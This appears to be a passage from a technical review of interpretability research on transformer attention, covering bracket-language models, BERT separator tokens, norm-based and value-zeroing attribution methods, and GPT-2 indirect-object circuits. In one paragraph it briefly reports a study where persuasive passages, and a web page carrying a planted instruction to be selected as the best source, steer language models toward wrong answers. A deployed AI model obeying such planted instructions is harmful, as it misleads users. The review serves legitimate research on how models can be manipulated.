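The ordinary models had not learned the language perfectly either, and their accuracy was far from optimal on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Models that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then penalized models during training for changing their prediction when a balanced string was added to the start of the input, and accuracy on long strings improved. The balance condition is therefore a property of the attention layer that helps predict behaviour, but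 a heat map of attention weights does not show it because it also depends on the value vectors.

Wen and colleagues extend the argument to weight matrices, proving that two models that do different things can share any single matrix. The proof builds both models by deleting weights from a large random network, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens in trained models. Their results are a strong argument against expecting every model that follows a rule to show it in its attention. They accept that recognisable patterns can emerge, but their results don't settle whether such a pattern indicates the rule.

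### Predicting a model's rule from its attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of one type of bracket as true or false. Each training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could label all of them correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. The two rules disagree on strings like "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes one before opening it. The researchers kept 1,000 such strings for testing. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they differed widely on the new ones.

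In "())(", the third position is a violation because closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. Li and colleagues looked at the attention from the token at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They called a head hierarchical if its weights separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. A hierarchical head could give all the violations either more weight than the other positions or less.

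Ninety-six percent of the two- and three-layer models with at least one hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. Sixty-eight percent of the models that followed the rule had such a head. The other 32% are consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that a model can track nesting without an attention pattern that shows it.

The 96% would be less impressive if most of the models followed the nesting rule anyway, so a better measure is how often the prediction ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Predictions based on hierarchical heads scored 0.85, but predictions based only on a model's size and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) scored 0.95. The heads were more useful for models trained with a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen.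 For those models, predictions from the heads scored 0.73, while predictions from the training settings were barely better than guessing, at 0.54. This second test is probably closer to practice, because someone inspecting a large language model usually has no collection of near-identical models to compare it with.

This is good evidence that an attention pattern can predict behaviour. To find out whether the patterns also cause it, Li and colleagues made every head in a model attend equally to all earlier positions. They distinguished two kinds of hierarchical head:

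- Violation-detecting heads always give violations more weight.
- Sign-matching heads do so only if the string as a whole has more closing than opening brackets. Otherwise, they give more weight to the other positions.

Replacing the attention patterns with equal weights made models with violation-detecting heads worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings, as one would expect, but made models with sign-matching heads better at it. The sign-matching pattern therefore hindered models from following the rule, even though both kinds of head predicted about equally well that a model would follow it. The same thing happened, more weakly, when the researchers altered one head at a time, and also when they replaced each pattern with its average instead of equal weights.

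It seems unlikely that the ablation merely made models say "false" more often. A bias toward "false" would look like following the nesting rule on the new strings, where the rule's answer is always "false", but it would also lower accuracy on the familiar strings, half of which are true. Accuracy on those strings fell by only 0.6% on average.

The reversal appears when Li and colleagues classify heads by their attention on the new strings. When they instead classify heads by their attention on familiar strings, removing the patterns tends to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds of head. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones, which may explain some of the difference. So the heads used for the forecast are not quite the same set as the heads that suppressed the rule.

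Even with that qualification, the result shows that an attention pattern can help predict which rule a model follows without explaining how the model follows it. Someone who saw a sign-matching head and concluded that the model checks nesting would usually be right. If they also concluded that the model uses that head to check nesting, they would have the head's role backwards. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

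The results on familiar strings also show that an ablation can be misleading. Equal attention hardly affected accuracy on these strings, and its effect on them only weakly predicted its effect on new ones (correlation 0.24). A model may have backup mechanisms that work on its training data but fail elsewhere. This is another reason for caution about the BERT heads that researchers could disable without harm, since those tests used ordinary examples of each task.

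Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Doesn't". Heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary in ordinary examples again predicted which rule a model would follow (0.76 on the same scale). Removing their patterns changed the models' use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average. The patterns had no detectable causal role here, so the reversal in the bracket models is probably not typical.

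There is some evidence that attention patterns can predict model behaviour in full-sized language models too. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated the attention heat maps of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, as images and trained a vision model to recognise their recurring shapes. From the shapes alone, they could predict whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of Java code correctly, with an accuracy of 55% to 70% depending on the task. Removing selected heads informative for this prediction raised StarCoder2's own accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made it collapse. This is causal evidence about the heads, but not specifically about their patterns, because removing a head also removes its output.

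### Total attention and concentrated attention

People who rely on attention in practice often look at the total attention a token receives. But when Dangal and Shakya made four language models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, the models did not use their context any better overall.

The 16–24% rise was relative, and the amounts of attention were small. Adding 2 to these tokens' scores before the softmax raised their average weight five positions back from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so one would expect a much larger rise if these tokens had started with only a small share of the attention.

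The study measured how much is lost with distance. On this measure, OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones. Llama-3.2-3B, tested with only two random seeds, got worse by up to 5 points. A uniform push could help some heads and disrupt others, so these results don't show whether a particular head's pattern affects behaviour.

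Dangal and Shakya also conclude that average attention does not predict how well a model retrieves information, but their comparison of models suggests that it does. They measured how much each model's attention falls between distances of 5 and 80 tokens, and how often the model ranked the right made-up name above three distractors at 80 tokens.

| Model | Fall in attention (%) | Right name ranked first (%) |
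|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-2 | 91.8 | 10.0 |

The model whose attention fell least did best, although they describe the gap between OPT and Llama as the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict. Comparing three models that differ in many other ways can't establish a link between attention and performance, but it provides no evidence against one. The results within each model support their conclusion better. As the distance increased from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT's score rose from 36% to 84% even though attention fell, but increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

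Researchers also often assume that a head with sharply focused attention must be doing something important. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, tested this in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. They studied its attention across table columns, which has three heads in each of 18 layers. They measured focus by entropy, which is low when a few positions get most of the attention. In the first layer, two heads had the same low entropy of 0.22 on a task where the answer was $a \cdot b + c$.

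Ablating one of these heads changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, but ablating the other had almost no effect. This difference is larger than the factor of five that Gupta and colleagues report, which compares the first head with the largest effect of heads 0 and 1 in any layer (about 0.016). The two focused heads also differed in this way on a second task, with 50 columns.

The two heads had equal entropy but may have attended to different columns, one containing useful information and the other irrelevant. Or they may have attended to similar columns and written different vectors. The experiment shows that concentration alone is a poor guide to causal importance, but not that attention patterns don't matter. Gupta and colleagues also describe "Head 2" as moving from the first layer to a late one when the task changes. In a standard transformer, though, the second head of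 one layer has no special connection to the second head of another, so it would be clearer to say that a different head mattered most.

### Replaying and freezing attention patterns

Changing one head's attention pattern gives a clearer causal test when the task depends on that pattern. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave four language models factual questions with four possible answers. They placed either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a particular wrong answer before the list of answers. The persuasive passage turned 34% to 63% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model.

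Sun and colleagues took cases where a model had switched to the wrong answer the passage recommended. They reran the persuasive prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the neutral prompt, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. For most heads, this made almost no difference. In Llama-3 8B, replacing the output of head L17H24 raised the probability by 47 percentage points, while the next largest increase was 12 points. They call heads with such large effects decision heads.

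Restoring a head's output changes both where the head attends and what it reads there. To separate the two, the experiment restored only the attention weights on the list of answers and left the value vectors as they were under persuasion. The table shows the average gain in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Decision head | Whole output restored | Attention weights only |
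|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | L17H24 | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | L29H11 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | L18H19 | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H29 | 28.4 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H31 | 36.1 | 28.2 |

The weights alone account for 70% to 89% of each head's effect, which is strong evidence that an attention pattern can cause a model's answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace used weights the network might never produce. That objection barely applies here, because each model produced the substituted weights itself on a nearly identical prompt.

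To study how the passage changes the decision head's attention, Sun and colleagues then needed a version that did not name the wrong answer. In one question, the right answer is Ferdinand Magellan, and the passage begins "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator", which becomes "A person was a skilled navigator" in the anonymised version. Llama-3 still answers Magellan when given the anonymised passage.

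They ran the anonymised prompt, but replaced an earlier attention layer's output at the answer options with its output there when the passage names Columbus. This upstream patch tends to lower the probability of the right answer, and they used two further operations to test whether it does so by redirecting the decision head.

Replaying a pattern tests whether the change in attention is enough to produce the effect:

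1. Run the anonymised prompt with the upstream patch and record the decision head's attention weights at the last token.
2. Run the anonymised prompt again without the patch.
3. During this second run, overwrite the decision head's weights at the last token with the recorded ones. The value vectors still come from the second run.
4. Compare the fall in the probability of the right answer with the fall that the upstream patch caused.

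Freezing a pattern tests whether the effect depends on the change in attention:

1. Run the anonymised prompt without the patch and record the decision head's attention weights at the last token.
2. Run it with the upstream patch, but make the decision head use the recorded weights.
3. Measure how much of the patch's effect remains.

Sun and colleagues also ran both tests in the other direction, patching activations from the anonymised prompt into the persuasive one. Replaying the decision heads' patterns reproduced much of the upstream effect, and freezing them removed much of it. Including a few other heads from nearby layers generally increased the share accounted for, by varying amounts. Some of the effect therefore reaches the answer by other routes.

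A third experiment changed the decision heads' keys, which affect only the attention weights. The researchers adjusted the key at the final token of each of the four options in turn to attract more attention to that option. A model that ignored the change would choose the favoured option 25% of the time. The models chose it in 56% to 90% of cases, while a similar adjustment to the value vectors left the rate at 25%. The adjustment was eight times the standard deviation of the altered feature, so the result is better evidence that attention can control the choice than of what happens at normal strengths.

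These results all come from questions with a fixed list of answers, and the patching experiments used only cases where persuasion had worked and the model was not close to undecided. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same heads matter when a model writes freely. On a second task, where a web page contained an instruction to select it as the best source, restoring the attention weights of Llama-3's decision head recovered 31.9 points, almost as many as the 32.2 recovered by restoring the head's whole output.

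### From cause to explanation

A decision head's attention pattern also helps explain the model's answer, because Sun and colleagues examined what the head writes. Its OV circuit copies the identity of the option it attends to. In Llama-3, the vector the head writes when attending to option B points in nearly the same direction as its average output when the model answers B. A high weight on an option therefore means the head is promoting that option.

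The pattern does not explain why one option attracted more attention than another. Sun and colleagues trace this difference to a single direction in the vectors at the answer options, and trace that direction to earlier heads that attend to the passage. The evidence for the link to earlier heads is weaker. At the tokens of the recommended answer, the selected earlier heads send about 40% of their attention to the passage, and 29% of that goes to the name of the answer. The researchers present these figures as descriptive, not as the causal effects of individual words. Anonymising the passage shows that the name matters, but their patches replace a head's whole output, including what it reads elsewhere. Patching eight earlier heads together also had uneven effects, carrying over 63% of the difference between the two Gemma-3 runs in one direction and only 12% in the other.

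Researchers can also test a description of a pattern directly. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces a head's attention with a short program and measures how the model then performs. If the model performs as well as before, the program has captured what matters about where the head attends. The test doesn't show what the head writes.

The label "decision head" comes from the tasks that Sun and colleagues chose, but it seems to fit better than "persuasion head" would. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies "router heads" in models that have to pick a word from a numbered list, including the same two heads in Qwen3 4B, the same head in Gemma-3 12B, and L17H24 in Llama-3.1, a later version of Llama-3. These heads probably select items from lists in general, and a persuasive passage is one of the things that can change which item they select.

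## BERT's attention to separator tokens, measured with vector norms

Over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. Clark and colleagues found this in 1,000 extracts from Wikipedia, each with two paragraphs and therefore two separators. Most extracts were 128 tokens long, so if attention were spread evenly, the two separators would together receive about 1.6% of it.

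In nearly every text, BERT's separator token receives more attention than any other token. Clark and colleagues tested whether this attention reflects importance by computing the gradient of BERT's error on hidden words with respect to each attention weight. The gradients for attention to the separator become very small from layer 5 onwards, where that attention becomes large, so small changes to it would barely affect the error.

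"What Does BERT Look At?" favors the explanation that attending to the separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing when its function does not apply. This would explain why, in the direct-object head, 8-10, most words other than nouns attend to the separator. The separator suits this purpose because it is in every training text and is never one of the hidden words. In many newer language models, a large share of attention similarly goes to the first token of the text. The paper also considers whether the separator might collect a summary of its paragraph for other heads to read. In that case, heads should attend to the whole paragraph when they update the separator, but more than 90% of the attention from separators goes to separators.

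A no-op requires that heads write very little when they attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues did not measure what the heads write.

### Weight multiplied by length

Kobayashi and colleagues did measure it. Position $j$ adds the vector $a_{ij} f(x_j)$ to the head's output, where $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector. They took the length of this added vector, also called its norm, as the size of the contribution:

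$$\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

Suppose a head attends to three tokens as follows.

| Token | Weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| "cat" | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| "slept" | 0.1 | 6 | 0.60 |

The separator has most of the weight but makes the smallest contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, using nearly the same Wikipedia extracts as Clark and colleagues. Punctuation, the separator and the marker that opens every text have high attention weights, but their contributions are generally small when measured as weight times vector length.

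Large attention weights tend to go with short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length is −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. A heat map of the weights is therefore most misleading about the markers. It can still mislead about ordinary words, since words with equal weights can have vectors of very different lengths. Lengths vary most in head 2-4, from about 1 to 12.7.

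The main text describes the −0.69 as the correlation between attention weight and vector length, but the appendix describes it as the correlation between the weight and the product of the two. If the appendix is right, the cancellation is even stronger, because the contribution would fall as the weight rises. Either way, the calculation pools all 144 heads, so much of the correlation may come from differences between heads, with those that attend to the separator a lot having short vectors for it.

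Short vectors would also account for the small gradients. If $L$ is BERT's error, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} \cdot f(x_j)$$

so a short $f(x_j)$ makes the gradient small. But this gradient holds the other weights fixed. In a working head, attention taken from the separator has to go somewhere else. If the separator has 90% of the weight and a researcher removes it and rescales the rest to sum to 1, every other token's contribution grows tenfold. The no-op reading therefore doesn't imply that attention to the separator is useless. The separator adds little itself, but its large weight keeps the other contributions small.

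Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that BERT treats common words in a similar way, so they ranked words by how often they occur in its training data. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed value vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. With the markers, commas and full stops left out, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for attention weight, so rarer words get somewhat more attention, but rarity is still much more closely related to length. Most of the variation in length comes from the value and output matrices, since the vectors vary less in length before these matrices are applied than after.

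### Word alignment in translation

Nobody has a correct answer for how much each token should contribute inside BERT, but in translation, people can mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers to translate from German to English. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight, or with the largest attention weight times vector length. They compared these pairs with human alignments using the alignment error rate, which is lower when the match is closer.

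A translation model generates one word at a time. Suppose it is translating "ein Schüler", has just generated "a", and is about to generate "student". The attention at this step might identify the source of the input word "a", which is "ein", or the source of the output word "student", which is "Schüler". Kobayashi and colleagues tested both possibilities and found that earlier layers mostly attended to the source of the input word, and later layers to the source of the output word.

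| Alignment error rate (%) | Aligned with output word | Aligned with input word |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weight times length, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Weight times length, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |

When attention is matched with the input word, including the vector length reduces the best layer's error from 29.8% to 25.0%. That is better than the 28.4% of fast_align, a program built for word alignment, but worse than the 21.0% of GIZA++, an older alignment program. Whether attention is matched with the input or output word matters more than whether the length is included. Someone who matched the weights only with the output word would conclude that the translator's attention aligns words badly. Matching with the input word also has a built-in advantage, because the researchers fed in the correct translation,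 while the word the model predicts may be wrong.

Much of the improvement comes from the end-of-sentence token, which plays a similar role to BERT's separator. It often gets a large weight, but its vector is short. When this token scored highest, Kobayashi and colleagues counted the English word as unaligned, whereas earlier studies had probably excluded the token. Excluding it would presumably improve the alignments from weights more than those from norms, so the 4.8-point gap may overstate the benefit of using norms for anyone who already excludes it.

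The result is otherwise fairly robust. With eight heads per layer instead of four, the error fell from 38.7% to 26.3%. The layer with the largest average contribution was also the best layer for input words, so a researcher could have found it without using the human alignments. But for output words, choosing the layer this way gave an error of 83.0%. A large contribution suggests that a layer matters to the translator, but it doesn't show which of the two words the layer helps with.

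### What length leaves out

The three contributions in the example, 0.35, 0.80 and 0.60, are the lengths of the vectors that the head adds together. Suppose the separator adds (0.35, 0), "cat" adds (0, 0.8) and "slept" adds (0, −0.6). The output is (0.35, 0.2). The vectors for the two words largely cancel, so the separator accounts for most of the output even though its vector is the shortest.

Each length still correctly measures how far the output would move if only that term were removed. Removing "cat" alone would move the output by 0.8, the length of its term. But removing both words would move it by only 0.2, so the lengths for single tokens cannot be added to get their combined effect. Terms also cancel in real models, such as the bracket-matching transformers of Wen, Liu and colleagues. Measured by length, both brackets of a cancelling pair would appear to matter.

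A vector's length also doesn't measure its direction, which determines what later layers do with the vector. If the next layer used only the first entry of the output above, the separator would be the only token with any influence. Two vectors of equal length can have opposite effects on the same prediction.

This leaves a gap in the case for the no-op, since a short vector could still matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction. Clark and colleagues' gradients help fill that gap because they reflect everything between the head and the prediction, so the two results together are better evidence than either alone.

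### Adding the rest of the layer

A head's output is only part of what a layer computes. The residual connection adds this output to the vector already at the position, and layer normalisation then rescales the entries of the sum. The feed-forward network follows, with its own residual connection and normalisation.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the norm measure as far as the first normalisation. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned number. With the standard deviation fixed at its actual value, every step is linear, so they could split the result exactly into one vector per input token, plus a constant. They then compared the part that comes from other tokens with the part that comes from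 the token itself:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from token } i \rVert}$$

The table gives the average of this mixing ratio, in per cent. The first row uses weights in place of lengths.

| Included in the measure | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weight times length | 85.2 | 84.4 |
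| … plus residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| … plus layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

The vector already at a position is much longer than what a layer's attention heads add to it, although a heat map makes it look as if the layer builds each new vector almost entirely from other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this difference in length is why researchers could disable so many heads in BERT with little harm.

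That is plausible, but a low ratio in each layer could still add up to a lot of mixing. If each layer kept 81% of the old vector, only 8% of the original would remain after 12 layers. This calculation is rough, because lengths are not shares. In the later layers, the vector preserved by the residual connection also contains information from other words already. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* and argued that the residual connection dominates the ratio. The ratio does vary sensibly with the task. In the middle and later layers, it is 19–30% for hidden words, which BERT has to guess from their context, and 15–20% overall.

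*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) next extended the analysis to include the second residual connection and the second normalisation. It left out the direct effect of the feed-forward network because the network is nonlinear, so its output cannot be divided exactly among the input tokens. It also combined the layers into one score for each input word, using a method called rollout. If a position in layer 2 draws 0.3 of its vector from a second position, and that position drew 0.5 of its own from "waste" in layer 1, this path gives "waste" a share of 0.15. Rollout adds up the shares over all paths by multiplying the layers' matrices.

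Modarressi and colleagues checked their scores against the gradient of the output multiplied by the input, a common measure of a word's importance. The table shows average rank correlations, all computed with rollout, for BERT models fine-tuned on film-review sentences (SST-2), sentence pairs (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

| Included in the measure | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
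| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weight times length | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| … plus residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| … plus first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| … plus second normalisation (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Using vector lengths helps a lot, and so does including the residual connection. But adding the first normalisation without the second removes the whole gain. A measure that covers more of the layer is therefore not always better. This counts against using the 2021 version to explain whole predictions, because it includes the first normalisation but not the second.

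Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, addressed the problem of direction. They also objected that a few entries in BERT's vectors have very large values, and that these dominate ordinary length because it squares each entry. Their method, ALTI, splits the output $y_i$ of the attention block into vectors $T_i(x_j)$ as Kobayashi and colleagues did, but scores a token by how close its vector is to the output:

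$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In the example with the output (0.35, 0.2), this sum is 0.55. The separator's vector is 0.2 away from the output, so it scores 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35. The vectors for "cat" and "slept" are 0.95 and 1.15 away, both more than 0.55, so they score zero. ALTI therefore attributes the whole output to the separator, even though removing "cat" alone would change the output more than removing the separator. Closeness to the output and vector length measure different things, and neither fully describes a token's contribution when vectors cancel.

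Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model's confidence dropped when they deleted the words ALTI ranked highest, and stayed high when they kept only those words. ALTI did better than the gradient methods for every model and dataset they tried, although the differences were small on short sentences and clear only on long reviews. This is more direct evidence of faithfulness than a correlation with gradients, but the model was not trained on texts with half their words missing.

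None of these methods includes the feed-forward network properly. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extended the norm measure to it and found that feed-forward blocks also change how much each token draws on its context, in both BERT-like models and models that predict the next word.

### Effective attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) had approached the separator puzzle differently in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asking which part of a head's attention weights has no effect on its output.

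BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so in a text of more than 64 tokens, some of these vectors must be weighted sums of others. Different weights can therefore produce exactly the same output. For example, if value vectors had one entry and three tokens had the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) would both give an output of 2.

Brunner and colleagues split the weights from each position into two parts at right angles to each other:

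$$a = a^{\parallel} + a^{\perp}, \qquad \sum_j a^{\parallel}_j f(x_j) = 0$$

The first part cancels out, so the second, called effective attention, produces the whole output. On the same kind of Wikipedia text, the peak at the separator in BERT's middle layers disappeared from effective attention. This agrees with the no-op reading and the norm results.

However, effective attention depends only on the output and the values, so it doesn't show where the head attended. In the example, it is about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) for both sets of weights. One set, (0, 1, 0), puts all the attention on the second token, yet effective attention is highest for the third. The distortion should be smaller in a real head, which has 64 entries to constrain the result.

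Effective attention also depends on the length of the text. In Brunner and colleagues' data, it was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens. A separator that receives most of the ordinary attention in a short sentence therefore also receives most of the effective attention, even if its vector is short. Kobayashi and colleagues pointed this out, and added that effective attention reflects only whether a weight cancels out, whereas their measure also reflects the length of each vector.

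Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, checked the separator result on five GLUE tasks, using Kovaleva and colleagues' classes of attention pattern. On the paraphrase task MRPC, vertical stripes, which mostly come from attention to markers, made up 31.8% of patterns under raw attention and 13.0% under effective attention. On the short film-review sentences of SST-2, their share fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. Effective attention to the separator and punctuation was lower than raw attention, but attention to the opening marker stayed about the same. Measured by vector norms, all three contribute little.

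The size of the change on MRPC is puzzling because its texts average 58 tokens in Brunner and colleagues' data, and the two kinds of attention should be the same for texts below 64 tokens. Sun and Marasović may have padded short texts to their limit of 128 tokens, which would allow more of the weights to cancel.

Two later papers disputed the theory. In one, *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues objected that Brunner and colleagues had considered only whether alternative weights give the same output. A head must also be able to produce those weights from its queries and keys, and the number of dimensions in the key vectors limits which weights it can produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made much the same objection to Jain and Wallace's altered weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights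 are closer to unique than the earlier proof implied, but not reliably unique.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, objected that effective attention can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as a share. They proposed "efficient attention", which removes only the parts of the weights that both cancel in the output and sum to zero. The remaining weights sum to 1. Naim and Asher also offer a proof that they are never negative, but a counterexample shows that the proof is wrong. With the values 1, 2 and 3 again and the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), efficient attention is about (0.76, 0.33, −0.09). These sum to 1 and give the same output of 1.15, but one is negative, so efficient attention does not solve the problem that motivated it.

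### Value zeroing

All of these measures try to calculate a token's contribution from the parts of a layer. Mohebbi and colleagues instead removed the token's contribution and ran the layer again. Their method, value zeroing, works as follows:

1. Run one layer normally and record the output vector at position $i$.
2. Set the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head of that layer. Leave all queries and keys alone, so that the attention weights stay the same.
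3. Run the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, both normalisations and the feed-forward network.
4. Measure how far the output at position $i$ has turned, using one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors.

Deleting token $j$ would change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights. Value zeroing leaves the weights unchanged and removes only the contribution of the token's value vectors to the heads' outputs. It also accounts for the feed-forward network without splitting it into parts.

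To validate the method, Mohebbi and colleagues used sentences in which a single cue word determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha … not disgust Anne", the missing verb must be "do" rather than "does" because "pictures" is plural. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, so it must have used the cue word. Attention weights identified the cue word less well than random scores. Multiplying the weights by vector length worked much better, and value zeroing worked better still. The norm measure that includes the residual connection and first normalisation would suggest that BERT barely uses the cue word.

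They ran two further tests. In one, they trained a classifier to tell from the vector at the missing verb whether the cue word was singular or plural. If a measure is right about which layers draw on the cue word, the classifier should do better in those layers. In the other test, they blanked out one word of the input at a time and recorded how much the probability of the right verb fell. The table shows the rank correlation of each measure with the two results for BERT before fine-tuning. (For the second test, they combined the layers with rollout.)

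| Measure | Classifier's success by layer | Effect of blanking out a word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Weight times length | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| … plus residual connection and first normalisation | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Value zeroing came first in both tests. Its lead over weight times length in the first test is not large for a comparison across only 12 layers. It may have an advantage in the second test because, like the test itself, it removes information. Even so, a correlation of 0.26 is low, and none of these scores is a good guide to what happens when a word is missing.

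GlobEnc had a correlation of 0.77 with gradients on film reviews but has essentially none with blanking out words here. The two results differ in both task and standard of comparison. Mohebbi and colleagues doubt that gradients are a sound standard, since different versions of them give conflicting results. They recommend tasks where the experimenter knows which word the model needs. That seems the better approach, although it limits the tests to simple cases.

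Value zeroing, as they use it, acts on all the heads of a layer at once, so it measures how much one token depends on another but doesn't identify the head responsible. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) applied both value zeroing and the norm measure to speech models. The persuasion experiments of Sun, Kong and colleagues tested individual heads more directly by restoring only a head's attention weights, which avoids having to decide how a vector's length or direction should count.

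## GPT-2 heads that attend to a word and lower its probability

Vector length and value zeroing estimate how much a position draws on a word, but not whether this makes the model more or less likely to produce that word. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, two heads attend to the correct answer of a simple task, as the most helpful heads do, but lower its probability.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found these heads while studying how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They call the task indirect-object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They built sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference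 averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. GPT-2 gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

### Path patching

When an experimenter patches a head's output, every later head can react, so the change in the answer mixes the head's own effect with those reactions. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final vector from which the model computes its logits. The method has five steps:

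1. Run the model on the original sentence and record every head's output.
2. Run it on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and record the outputs again. No name is repeated here, so there is no single right answer.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the second sentence. Hold every other head at its output from step 1, and let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute.
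4. Record what the receiver gets in this run.
5. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it compute normally. Compare the logit difference with its original value.

If the receiver is the final vector, only the calculation of the logits comes after it. The other heads' outputs cannot change, so any change in the logits must come from the sender, either directly or through the MLPs. The method therefore counts effects that pass through the MLPs as part of a head's "direct" effect.

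Wang and colleagues tested every head at the last word of the sentence in this way, and only a few in the final layers had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally push the model towards the right name. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised the logit difference, so they normally push the model away from the right name.

### Five heads with similar attention patterns

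From the last word, "to", the three helpful heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues called them name movers because they hypothesised that these heads copy whichever name they attend to. In one of two tests of this hypothesis, they compared the attention weight on a name with how far the head's output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit. Across 500 sentences, the correlation was above 0.81.

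The second test simulated full attention to a name. They took the vector at the name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The copy score is how often the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

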